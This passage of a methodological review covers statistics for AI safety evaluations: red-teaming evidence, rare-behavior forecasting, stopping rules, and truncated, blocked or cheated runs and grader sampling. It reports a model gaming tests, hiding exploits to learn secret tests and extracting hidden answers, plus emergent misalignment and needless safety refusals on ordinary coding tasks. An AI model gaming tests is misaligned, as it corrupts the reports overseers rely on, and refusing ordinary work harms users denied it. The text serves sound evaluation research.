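Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would favor safety by a factor of 9, about the same as 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains 100 attempts, because the attacker adapts each attempt to the last. The calculation requires both success rates, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report how often a procedure succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous capability.

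Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical maximum, but the limit depends on how much each run costs. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, so that a behavior with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear about 500 times per prompt, enough to keep the standard error below 5% of the estimated rate. This was feasible because the model was very small, responses had at most 50 tokens, and a simple text search did the grading. It would be too expensive for long agent runs. Xun and colleagues also tested cheaper ways of producing realistic examples of rare behavior, such as special system prompts and fine-tuning, but found none that was both cheap and faithful to the original model.

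### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

A deployed model may receive far more requests than any test contains, so some will probably be more dangerous than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how much more dangerous those requests would be. They estimated the per-prompt rate p for every test prompt, even where ordinary testing would have shown no failures, and studied how the highest rates grow with the number of prompts.

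They converted each rate p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

On such a line, −log₁₀ p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest rate is about 1 in a million among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecast is therefore 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, which is a rate of 0.2%, and 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, which is a rate of 1.7%.

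Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A forecast that can be wrong by a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a failure is likely to appear after release, but not for setting a precise limit.

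Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which Jones and colleagues could calculate directly from token probabilities. Teams without access to those probabilities have to estimate each rate by sampling. In a smaller experiment that used sampling, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts remained accurate, but they included only substances for which the highest rate among 100 prompts was below 50%. With 100 samples per prompt, a team usually can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero, so it could not have made the forecast in the example above.

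The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts to the model breaks this assumption. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and gave no error bars. They expect the line to continue to billions of requests but have not tested this.

### Adding runs until a result appears

The calculations so far assume that the team chose the number of runs without looking at the results. Suppose a prompt has a true harmful-answer rate of 3%, and a team runs it until the first harmful answer, then reports one divided by the number of runs. Over many experiments, the reported rate averages 10.8%. In 3% of them, the first answer is harmful and the team reports a rate of 100%.

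Selective stopping can also make a model look safer than it is. If a model fails on 2% of prompts, a test of 100 independent prompts will find no failures 13% of the time. A developer who tries up to five new sets of 100 prompts and reports only the first set with no failures will have such a result to publish 51% of the time.

Stopping data collection as soon as two models differ significantly raises the false positive rate. If the models are equally safe, a single standard significance test will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. A team that repeats the test after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will find a false difference about 14% of the time. With 20 batches, the figure is about 25%.

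The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. Kaur recommends publishing the sampling plan, the smallest effect of interest and the decision criteria before the test. A team that wants the option of a second batch can plan two significance tests, each at the 2.5% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. A team can also plan to stop after a fixed number of failures, r, where r is at least 2. If the rth failure comes on run N, then (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

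### Choosing m and k with a fixed budget

If new prompts cost nothing, the variance formula favors as many prompts as possible with one sample each. In practice, someone has to write and check each prompt, or build an environment for an agent. The value of k that gives the smallest error for a given budget is then

k = √[(cost of a new prompt / cost of a sample) × (mean of p(1 − p) / variance between prompts)]

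In the running example, the second ratio is 0.12/0.04, or 3. If a new prompt uses as much of the budget as 12 samples, the best k is √(12 × 3) = 6. A budget equivalent to 1,800 samples then covers 100 prompts with six samples each, and the standard error is 2.4 points. With one sample per prompt, the same budget covers 138 prompts and the standard error is 3.4 points. With 30 samples per prompt, it covers 42 prompts and the standard error is 3.2 points.

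A team can choose both numbers in six steps:

1. Write down the target quantity, including the temperature, the aggregation rule and whether the claim covers only these prompts or all similar ones. Also write down the smallest difference that would change a decision.
2. Run a pilot, for example 30 prompts with five samples each. For each prompt, multiply the observed p(1 − p) by 5/4 to correct for the small number of samples, and average the results. To estimate the variance between prompts, take the variance of the 30 observed rates and subtract a fifth of that average.
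3. For a claim about similar prompts, calculate k from the formula above and spend the rest of the budget on new prompts. If these run out, put what remains into more samples. For a claim about a fixed set, divide the budget by the number of prompts. An any-of-k rate needs at least k samples per prompt, whatever the formula gives.
4. If the behavior may be rare, check that the number of independent prompts is at least three divided by the highest acceptable rate. To rule out a mean rate above 0.5%, for example, the team needs about 600 prompts without a single failure.
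5. Calculate the expected standard error before running the full test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the team needs a standard error no larger than the difference divided by 2.8. When comparing two models, use the same prompts for both and analyze the difference on each prompt, which cancels much of the variation between prompts. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, increasing k from 1 to 10 reduced the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8. If the expected error is still too large, the team should make a narrower claim or find more money.
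6. Fix m, k and the stopping rule, and keep the pilot out of the final estimate. After the last run, compute the standard error from the per-prompt averages, and cluster it if several prompts share a template.

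## Handling truncated, blocked and failed runs

Some runs may not produce a usable verdict, even when the number of runs is fixed in advance. In the opening example, 40 of 1,000 outputs were unscorable, and counting them as compliance instead of refusals would have raised the compliance rate from 9.6% to 13.6%. How missing runs are counted matters more when there are more of them, or when the behavior under study makes a run more likely to go missing.

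### Why runs go missing

| Kind of unscorable run | What happened | Which runs it tends to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | The output reached the token limit | Long ones, such as detailed compliance, long reasoning and repetition loops |
| Blocked | A provider's classifier, a separate model that screens text, stopped the request or the answer | Those that look most harmful |
| Malformed | The output lacks the format that the scoring software expects | Depends on the format; a plain-text refusal fails a test that requires JSON |
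| Incoherent | The text makes no sense | Those drawn at high temperatures or from heavily fine-tuned models |
| Lost to an error | A server, network connection or tool failed | Often none in particular, but timeouts remove long runs |

Few of these causes affect runs at random. For example, an agent that wrongly deletes files may crash the program that records its actions. If the team discards crashed runs, it also discards this instance of misbehavior.

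Teams usually drop unscorable runs, retry them, count them as safe or count them as failures. Counting them as failures is ambiguous in a jailbreak test. It makes the model look safer if "failure" means a failed attack, and less safe if it means a failed safety test. In a test of dangerous capabilities, counting unscorable runs as failures makes the model look less capable and therefore less dangerous.

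### Bounds on the rate

Suppose that 30 of 200 runs show the behavior, 140 do not and 30 are unscorable.

| Rule for the 30 unscorable runs | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 30/200 | 15.0% |
| Drop | 30/170 | 17.6% |
| Count as showing the behavior | 60/200 | 30.0% |

The first and last rows give bounds on the rate for all 200 runs, which lies between 15% and 30% whatever the missing runs would have shown. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of runs that could not be scored, here 15 percentage points. Dropping those runs gives a figure inside the bounds, but it is correct only if they would have shown the behavior as often as the others did, which means about 5 of the 30.

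A confidence interval doesn't cover this uncertainty. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval around 17.6% is ±5.7 points, so its upper end is well below 30%. Ten times as many runs would narrow the interval to ±1.8 points, but the bounds would stay 15 points apart.

Bounds this wide often can't show which of two models is safer. If a second model shows the behavior in 20% of 200 runs, with none missing, either model could be the safer one. The team can calculate how often the missing runs would have to show the behavior to reverse the ranking. The first model reaches 20% if 10 of its 30 unscorable runs would have shown the behavior. That rate, 33%, is nearly twice the rate in its scored runs. Reading the 30 transcripts may show whether it is plausible.

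When a behavior is rare, even a small share of unscorable runs can make its rate much less certain. If 1,000 runs include 2 harmful outputs and 10 unscorable ones, the harmful rate is between 0.2% and 1.2%. Any-of-k rates are also sensitive to missing verdicts, because a single one leaves a prompt undecided if all its other samples are clean. If 5% of runs go missing at random and k is 20, about 64% of prompts will lack at least one verdict.

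### Retrying until an output parses

Many programs resample when they can't parse an output. This fills every gap in the table of results, but it over-represents the kinds of output that parse more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of its outputs, and the software can parse 95% of the misbehaving outputs but only 75% of the others. Of every 100 first attempts, 19 misbehave and parse, and 60 behave well and parse, so 19/79, or 24%, of the parsed outputs misbehave. Retries draw from the same distribution, so the misbehavior rate in the final data will also be about 24%, however many retries the program allows.

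If the parsing rates were reversed, the team would report 16.5%. On a single prompt, retrying has the same bias as dropping the unreadable outputs but is harder to notice because no runs appear to be missing. A team that wants 200 parsed outputs in the first case will make about 253 attempts and discard 53. If it has kept a count, it can use all 253 attempts to calculate bounds of 19% and 40%, and the true rate lies between them.

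Retrying is harmless when the error was equally likely for any output, such as when a busy server rejects a request. Retrying after a timeout can bias the sample toward shorter outputs, because long outputs are more likely to time out. When an output is malformed, repairing its format is usually better than resampling, because a person or a more lenient parser can often extract the answer from the original text and keep the sample in the data.

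### Token limits and output length

In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens a model could generate changed attack success by up to 30%. They set a common limit of 512 tokens so that attack methods would be comparable.

A short output limit can make a model look safer than it is by cutting off a compliant answer before the harmful steps appear. It can also make the model look less safe by cutting off an answer that begins with "Sure, here is" before the model declines, because a grader that looks mainly at the opening would count that answer as compliance.

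A 512-token limit is enough for most chatbot answers, but reasoning models can use it up before they begin to answer, and a higher default effort setting makes this more likely. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reran a mathematical reasoning experiment whose original paper reported a 512-token limit but no truncation rate. That limit cut off 45.0% of the rerun's reasoning chains on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A second model still hit a 4,096-token limit on 22% of the problems.

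In the original experiment, certain reasoning patterns were associated with wrong answers. Truncation alone could create this association, because hard problems produce both longer chains and more errors, and a chain that is cut off looks like one that never reached an answer.

Finished outputs can be a poor guide to the rest. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) gave a model 512 tokens for both reasoning and answer on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. Accuracy was 99.0% when the model finished and 31.8% when it ran out of tokens. A paper that dropped the truncated outputs would report 99.0%, but only for the problems the model finished within 512 tokens. Part of the gap comes from problem difficulty, so removing the limit would not necessarily raise the lower figure to 99%.

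Some models also write longer outputs than others, so excluding truncated outputs can remove very different shares of each model's data. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, ran its models at temperature 0 with a limit of 7,168 tokens and excluded truncated outputs from its results. This removed about 12–13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs and none of GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet 4's. Gemini wrote two to three times as much for the same prompts and sometimes repeated a single character until it reached the limit. The exclusion rule removed these loops, although they are arguably formatting errors.

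Unequal truncation is a particular problem when an experiment measures a small difference. *CleanScore* (2026) tests whether models score higher on published benchmark questions than on fresh versions of them, which would suggest that the models had seen the published ones in training. For one model, the difference was +1.5 points, but removing every question with a truncated version changed it to −0.8 points. For two other models, the same step changed the result by only 0.2 points. A rerun with a new token limit reduced truncation to between 0% and 2.0%. For the model with 2.0%, 11 of the 12 truncated outputs were answers to fresh questions, so truncation can fall almost entirely on one side of a comparison even when the overall rate is low.

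Raising the limit can reduce truncation, but it doesn't help runs stuck in repetition loops, which will use up any limit. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of search methods for mathematics and agent records, successive increases cut a problem-solving model's truncation rate from 80% to 50% and then to 31%. The paper suggests that the remaining truncation reflects the difficulty of the problems at least as much as the limit.

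Raising the token limit is sometimes unnecessary. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted training problems by difficulty, using 128 samples for each problem. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced truncation from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the problems selected at the two limits overlapped by 89.8%, compared with 87.7% for two runs at the same limit. The higher limit therefore changed the selection no more than ordinary sampling noise did. Researchers can check for this by rerunning part of an experiment at a higher limit and comparing the difference in results with the difference between two runs with identical settings.

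Software that checks only whether an output parses can miss truncation. *Retrieved but not ranked* also used a reasoning model as a grader, and the grader hit its token limit in 63.3% of 2,000 responses. All of those responses still parsed, presumably because the software found something that looked like a verdict in the unfinished reasoning. The study discarded the whole condition. Providers return a finish reason with each output, and checking it would have exposed the problem because it shows whether the model stopped by itself or reached the limit.

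### An audit for truncation

A team can measure how much truncated outputs affect its results without rerunning the experiment. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) did this for tests of refusal, needless refusal, instruction following and resistance to users who insist on a false claim. Wang, Yu and Zhang sampled each prompt 40 times and had the grader judge truncated outputs along with the rest.

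For each model and test, they multiplied two numbers. The first is the truncation rate, r. The second is the pass-rate gap, Δ, which is the pass rate of truncated outputs minus that of finished ones. The product has a simple meaning, because

overall pass rate = pass rate of finished outputs + r × Δ

The product is therefore the exact difference in pass rate between keeping the truncated outputs and dropping them. If 12% of outputs are truncated and they pass 40 points less often than the others, keeping them lowers the pass rate by 4.8 points. Wang's team flagged any combination of model and test for which the product was at least 4 points in either direction.

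Among the nine models used to set the difficulty scale, the audit flagged 1 of 36 combinations. Among five further models, it initially flagged 8 of 20. The researchers then raised the token limit for the two reasoning models in that group, fixed the instruction-following grader so it ignored the models' reasoning, and reran the test of resistance to pressure. Three flags remained, which the table shows below the largest improvement.

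| Model and test | Truncated | Pass-rate gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, resistance to pressure, before | 95.7% | −31 points | −29.7 points |
| The same, after | 8.1% | −28 points | −2.3 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, instruction following, after | 48.5% | −45 points | −21.8 points |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, instruction following, after | 22.0% | −42 points | −9.2 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, refusal of harmful requests, after | 12.0% | −40 points | −4.8 points |

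The limit in the second row was 24,287 tokens. Because the team changed several things between the two audits, the fall from eight flags to three doesn't measure the effect of the token limit alone. The drop in the share of outputs that reached the limit, from 95.7% to 8.1%, is better evidence, since repairing the grader can't change that share.

The product equals the error from truncation only if the truncated outputs, once finished, would have passed as often as the others, so it is not the upper bound that Wang and colleagues describe. In the third row, 48.5% of the outputs are incomplete, so the bounds on the true pass rate are 48.5 points apart, more than twice the product. The audit can also miss heavy truncation when the gap is small. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B hit the limit on 14.0% of its outputs in the refusal test, but the product was only 1.7 points, too small for the audit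 to flag. The audit is useful for finding the worst cases, but a team should report the truncation rate beside it.

The refusal results also show that dropping truncated outputs usually makes a model look safer. In all nine of the original models and four of the five others, truncated outputs were safe less often than finished ones. The exception, phi-4, had almost no truncated outputs. Refusals are short, so the outputs that reach the limit are disproportionately compliant. Qwen3-30B-A3B hit the limit on 22.9% of its outputs, and dropping them would have raised its share of safe answers by 10 points.

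Some of the gap comes from the prompts, because elaborate attack prompts can produce both longer answers and more harmful ones. Wang's team traced the truncation in Qwen3-30B-A3B to loops in which the model endlessly added accent marks to letters, so a higher limit would not have helped much.

### Counting missing answers as failures

Capability benchmarks usually treat a missing answer as a wrong one. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) followed this rule for 100 hard programming problems, with five attempts at each, then rescored the same attempts without the empty ones. It compared single calls to a model with a "manager" arrangement, in which fresh copies of the same model plan the work and pass it on through shared files.

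| Model, single call | Attempts that hit the limit | Attempts without code | Score, empty counted as wrong | Score, empty dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 150 of 500 | 35 | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 of 500 | 20 | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11 of 500 | 10 | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 of 500 | 9 | 90.4% | 92.1% |

Some attempts that reached the limit could still be scored. At least 115 of the 150 truncated attempts by Qwen3.8-27B contained code, often because the model had found a solution and then kept rechecking it. Discarding all truncated attempts would have excluded those solutions.

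The 35 empty attempts are unusual because there is some evidence of what the missing runs would have shown. With the manager arrangement, the same model solved 28 of them (80%), compared with 92.4% of all attempts. So the empty attempts were on harder problems than average, but the model could solve most of them. Counting them all as wrong understated its ability, while dropping them assumed that they were no harder than the rest. Raising the limit to 250,000 tokens increased the single-call score by 3.2 points, to 70.0%. Even then, the model's reasoning became unstable in eight attempts and used all the tokens without producing code, and in one of these it wrote the same phrase 7,743 times.

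The rule also affects the paper's main comparison. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a manager scored 93.0%, which is 2.6 points above a single call to Fable 5 when empty attempts count as wrong, but only 0.9 points above it when they are dropped. The lead shrinks because Fable 5 had nine empty attempts and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a manager had none. Gao and colleagues attribute six of the nine to safety refusals on ordinary programming problems.

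### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A run can also finish without giving a valid result, for example because the model cheated. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, met this problem in June when it evaluated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software.

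METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the result under two other rules.

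| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. In the earlier example with 200 runs, the highest rate was only twice the lowest. The spread is wider here because a time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take 16 hours or more. Reclassifying a handful of runs can therefore change the estimate a lot.

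Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving problems that it had bypassed. All three estimates depend on how well METR detects cheating, since runs with undetected cheating still count as ordinary successes.

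METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This is reasonable when the bounds are too wide to be useful, but it means that the time horizon contributed little to the safety judgment.

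METR also believes that the prompts in its test software and the task wording can influence how often a model cheats. Rerunning the affected tasks with the loopholes closed would give direct evidence of what the model can do without cheating, which no rule for handling the existing runs can provide.

### Filters for incoherent answers

Studies of emergent misalignment also discard complete runs whose answers are incoherent. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. A grader model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. The team excluded answers with a coherence score below 50 and counted the rest as misaligned if their alignment score was below 30.

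The filter helps distinguish broken models from malicious ones. Fine-tuning can damage a model so that it produces nonsense, and a grader may give nonsense a low alignment score even though it expresses no harmful intention.

But the filter also changes the denominator from all answers to coherent answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 980 are coherent and 100 are both coherent and misaligned. The reported rate is 10.2%. After further fine-tuning, the model still gives 100 coherent misaligned answers, but only 600 of its 1,000 answers are coherent. The reported rate rises to 16.7%, although a user would see coherent misaligned answers as often as before.

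Differences of this size occur in practice. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports 67% coherence for earlier misaligned models and 99% for its own. A rate of 30% among coherent answers is 20% of all answers at 67% coherence and almost 30% at 99%. Readers can convert one rate into the other only if the paper gives the share of coherent answers.

A rate can reasonably be computed over coherent answers, which shows what the model does when it still works properly, or over all answers, which shows what a user would see. Howard and colleagues used all answers and counted incoherent outputs as lost refusals. If they had dropped those outputs, their models would have appeared to keep more of their refusals at high temperatures.

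### Blocked requests and fallback models

Many providers screen requests and answers with classifiers, and a block can look like a normal response. Anthropic's API can return a successful response with "refusal" as its stop reason. Google's Gemini API can return a response with no answer and put the reason for the block in a separate field. Software that reads only the answer text will record these blocks as empty or partial outputs from the model.

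When a blocked request returns an empty output, its score depends on the grader. A grader that searches for stock refusal phrases will find none and may count the request as a successful attack, while a grader model will probably label the output safe. The same block can therefore raise or lower the attack success rate, even though the model under test may never have received the request.

How to count a blocked run depends on whether the claim is about the model or the service around it. A company that wants to know what its users will receive can count a block as a safe outcome, because no harmful answer reached anyone. Blocked runs can't be counted as safe in a claim about the model's own tendencies. The classifier stops the requests and answers that look most dangerous, so the runs it removes are probably the ones in which the model would have misbehaved most. In a test of capability,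 a block doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

The cleanest solution is to test the model without the classifier, which usually requires the developer's help. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a version it calls "railfree", which presumably has fewer safeguards. Teams without such access can report the number of blocks and calculate the bounds.

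A fallback model makes blocks harder to see, because the user gets a normal answer from a different model. Suppose a team sends 200 harmful requests to a model with fallback switched on. The requested model answers 160, 24 of them harmfully. A classifier blocks the other 40 and passes them to a second model, which answers 2 of them harmfully.

| Quantity | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from the whole service | 26/200 | 13% |
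| Requested model, blocked requests dropped | 24/160 | 15% |
| Requested model, lower bound | 24/200 | 12% |
| Requested model, upper bound | 64/200 | 32% |

The 13% is correct for the service, but a paper that reported it under the requested model's name would be describing a mixture of two models. The second model's 40 answers don't show what the first would have done, so the bounds for the first are as wide as if those answers were missing. Fallback can also hide a change between versions of a model. If two versions share the same fallback and the classifier blocks most of the difficult requests, both will score alike even if one would have complied far more often.

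A team testing one particular model should turn off fallback to other models where it can. If it can't, it should record which model gave each answer, if the provider reports this, and treat answers from any other model as blocked runs.

Screening can also affect the grader, which has to read the harmful text to judge it. If 30% of outputs are harmful and the provider blocks the grader on a fifth of those but on none of the others, dropping the missing verdicts lowers the measured rate to 25.5%. Wang's team excluded unparseable verdicts from at least part of its data. This does not bias the measured rate if the grader fails equally often on harmful and harmless outputs, which a team can check by having people label a sample of the outputs with no usable verdict.

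## Setting the grader's own sampling

A language model used as a grader samples its verdict token by token, just as the model under test samples its answer, so every measured rate depends on two random draws. The grader's draw has its own temperature, seed and defaults, and the team can repeat it to collect several votes on one output.

Researchers set the grader's temperature in very different ways. According to Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the most common grader temperatures are 0.1 and 1.0, and researchers choose them largely out of habit. The standard grader for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, defaults to 0.5, but *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a study of its mental health conversations, changed this to 0. Larsen used two graders in the same paper, running Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0 but setting no temperature for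 Claude 3.5 Haiku, which therefore ran at the default of 1.0. If the two graders disagree, the cause could be the models or the temperatures.

### A safety tool with no grader temperature

Japan's AI Safety Institute built aisev, an open-source evaluation tool for businesses that develop or operate AI systems (Japan AISI, 2026). Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev's code calls the grader without setting a temperature or seed, so the provider applies its default temperature of 1.0. As a result, verdicts on borderline outputs changed between identical runs. Over 20 runs, disagreement on a single item reached about 50%, meaning it passed about as often as it failed.

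Tamba then tested whether temperature 0 would fix this, using 690 calls in seven conditions covering two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Temperature 0 reduced the changes in verdict but didn't eliminate them. Even with top-k set to 1, which leaves only the most probable token, the verdict still changed on one or two of seven borderline items, probably because of the rounding differences described earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have no temperature setting, so teams that use either model as a grader can't apply even this partial fix.

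The seven items were borderline, so the test doesn't show how common such items are. If the grader's verdict were a coin toss on 50 of 1,000 outputs, the overall rate would have a standard deviation of only about 0.35 percentage points across repeated gradings. This variation matters more when a decision depends on individual verdicts. If a company releases a system only when it passes every item, and the verdicts on five items are coin tosses, an otherwise perfect system will pass about 3% of the time.

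### What a lower temperature changes

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much of this variation temperature 0 removes. For each of 29 questions, two OpenAI models chose the better of two answers 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the grader's most common verdict on that question.

| Grader | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
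|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Flip rates varied widely between questions. At temperature 1, the median flip rate was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each grader exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, and graders would probably flip less often on pairs with a clear winner.

Some of the remaining changes at temperature 0 may not be random. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a deterministic grader that always picked the first one would have a flip rate near 50%. GPT-4.1-mini reached 50% on one question at temperature 0. The smaller number of trials also accounts for a little of the improvement. When a grader is equally likely to pick either answer, the average flip rate is 44% over 50 trials but 38% over 10, because small samples tend to be more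 lopsided.

To compare repeatability with accuracy, Li's team had graders judge pairs of answers ten times at each of six temperatures and checked the verdicts against human preferences. The table shows results on MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot questions, when the grader gave its verdict without reasoning first. Consistency is the share of consecutive repeats that gave the same verdict.

| Grader and method | Agreement with people, T = 0.01 | Agreement with people, T = 1 | Consistency, T = 0.01 | Consistency, T = 1 |
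|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, compares two answers | 61% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, scores each separately | 54% | 54% | 95% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B, compares two answers | 59% | 59% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B, scores each separately | 51% | 50% | 98% | 87% |

Raising the temperature to 1 made the verdicts less repeatable but hardly changed how often they matched human preferences. Much higher temperatures also broke the output format. When Qwen3-Next-80B had to give reasons while comparing two answers, the share of unusable verdicts rose from 4% at temperature 0.01 to 37% at temperature 3.

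Scores can also become noisier without changing the overall order of the outputs. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a model grade responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, on a scale from −10 to +10. The model graded 30 stored responses, ten from each of three intended levels of sycophancy, five times at each of three temperatures, for 450 calls in total.

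| Grader temperature | Average standard deviation of a response's five scores | Rank correlation with the intended level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.88 |

The order held partly because the test used three widely spaced levels, the two extremes and a neutral midpoint, and partly because Bohacek and colleagues averaged the five scores before ranking. In their full set of responses, the average scores for the three sycophantic levels were only 0.4 points apart, so a single grading at temperature 1 could easily misorder responses from two of those levels.

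Noise in the scores matters more when a study applies a cutoff, as the emergent misalignment study did when it counted responses with alignment scores below 30 as misaligned. Suppose the sycophancy cutoff is 5 and a response scores 5.5 on average. About 31% of gradings fall below the cutoff if the standard deviation is 1, but practically none do if it is 0.07.

Lowering the grader's temperature can shift the measured rate, just as lowering the tested model's temperature can. At temperature zero, a grader that gives single-token verdicts always returns the likelier verdict. Teams should therefore use the same grader temperature for every model they compare.

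### Repeatable but wrong

A grader at temperature 0 can repeat the same mistake every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders at temperature 0 and found that the most repeatable one, Qwen 3 8B, was also the most biased by the order of the answers. It scored 0.992 for agreement with its own earlier verdicts, where 1 is perfect. But when every pair appeared in both orders, it chose the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased grader.

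Safety graders make similar mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 graders at temperature 0 on pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. Most graders' verdicts hardly changed between runs, but those of the other three changed by 3.1% to 5.7%. The researchers then added an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer, and asked the graders whether the altered version or the original was safer. In one example, the altered answer opened with a refusal to write ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory, followed by the tweets.

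GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the version with the apology, although the correct verdict was a tie. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. A model that apologizes before complying could look safer in every repeat of the test. These graders date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be less affected by apologies.

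Lowering the temperature doesn't necessarily fix inconsistent reasoning either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used two measures of how inconsistently a grader compares answers, and both stayed almost constant between temperatures 0.1 and 0.9. For Qwen3-4B on the harder questions, one measure was 0.378 or 0.379 at all five temperatures tested.

To find out whether a grader is correct, a team has to compare its verdicts with human labels. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, chose its graders by their agreement with physicians' labels on 997 items. It fixed the selection rule beforehand, used the mean of three gradings for the main candidate, and treated different effort settings of the same model as separate candidates. Human labels have limits too, since two physicians who judged the same 911 items agreed on only 75.6% of them.

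### One verdict, a majority or unanimity

A team that collects several votes on each output needs a rule for combining them. The table shows how often each of three rules counts an output as harmful, assuming the votes are independent.

| Chance that one vote says "harmful" | One vote | Majority of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 72.9% |

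A majority vote makes the verdict more stable when the grader usually gives the same answer, but it can't settle an output that the grader judges harmful half the time. Requiring all three verdicts to be "harmful" uses the same arithmetic as the all-of-k rate, applied to several verdicts on one output instead of several outputs. It nearly eliminates random false alarms, but it would miss about 27 of 100 harmful outputs that the grader recognizes 90% of the time. Counting an output as harmful if any of the three verdicts is "harmful" catches 99.9% of those outputs, but it also counts 87.5% of the outputs that the grader judges harmful half the time. This last rule is useful for deciding which outputs people should read.

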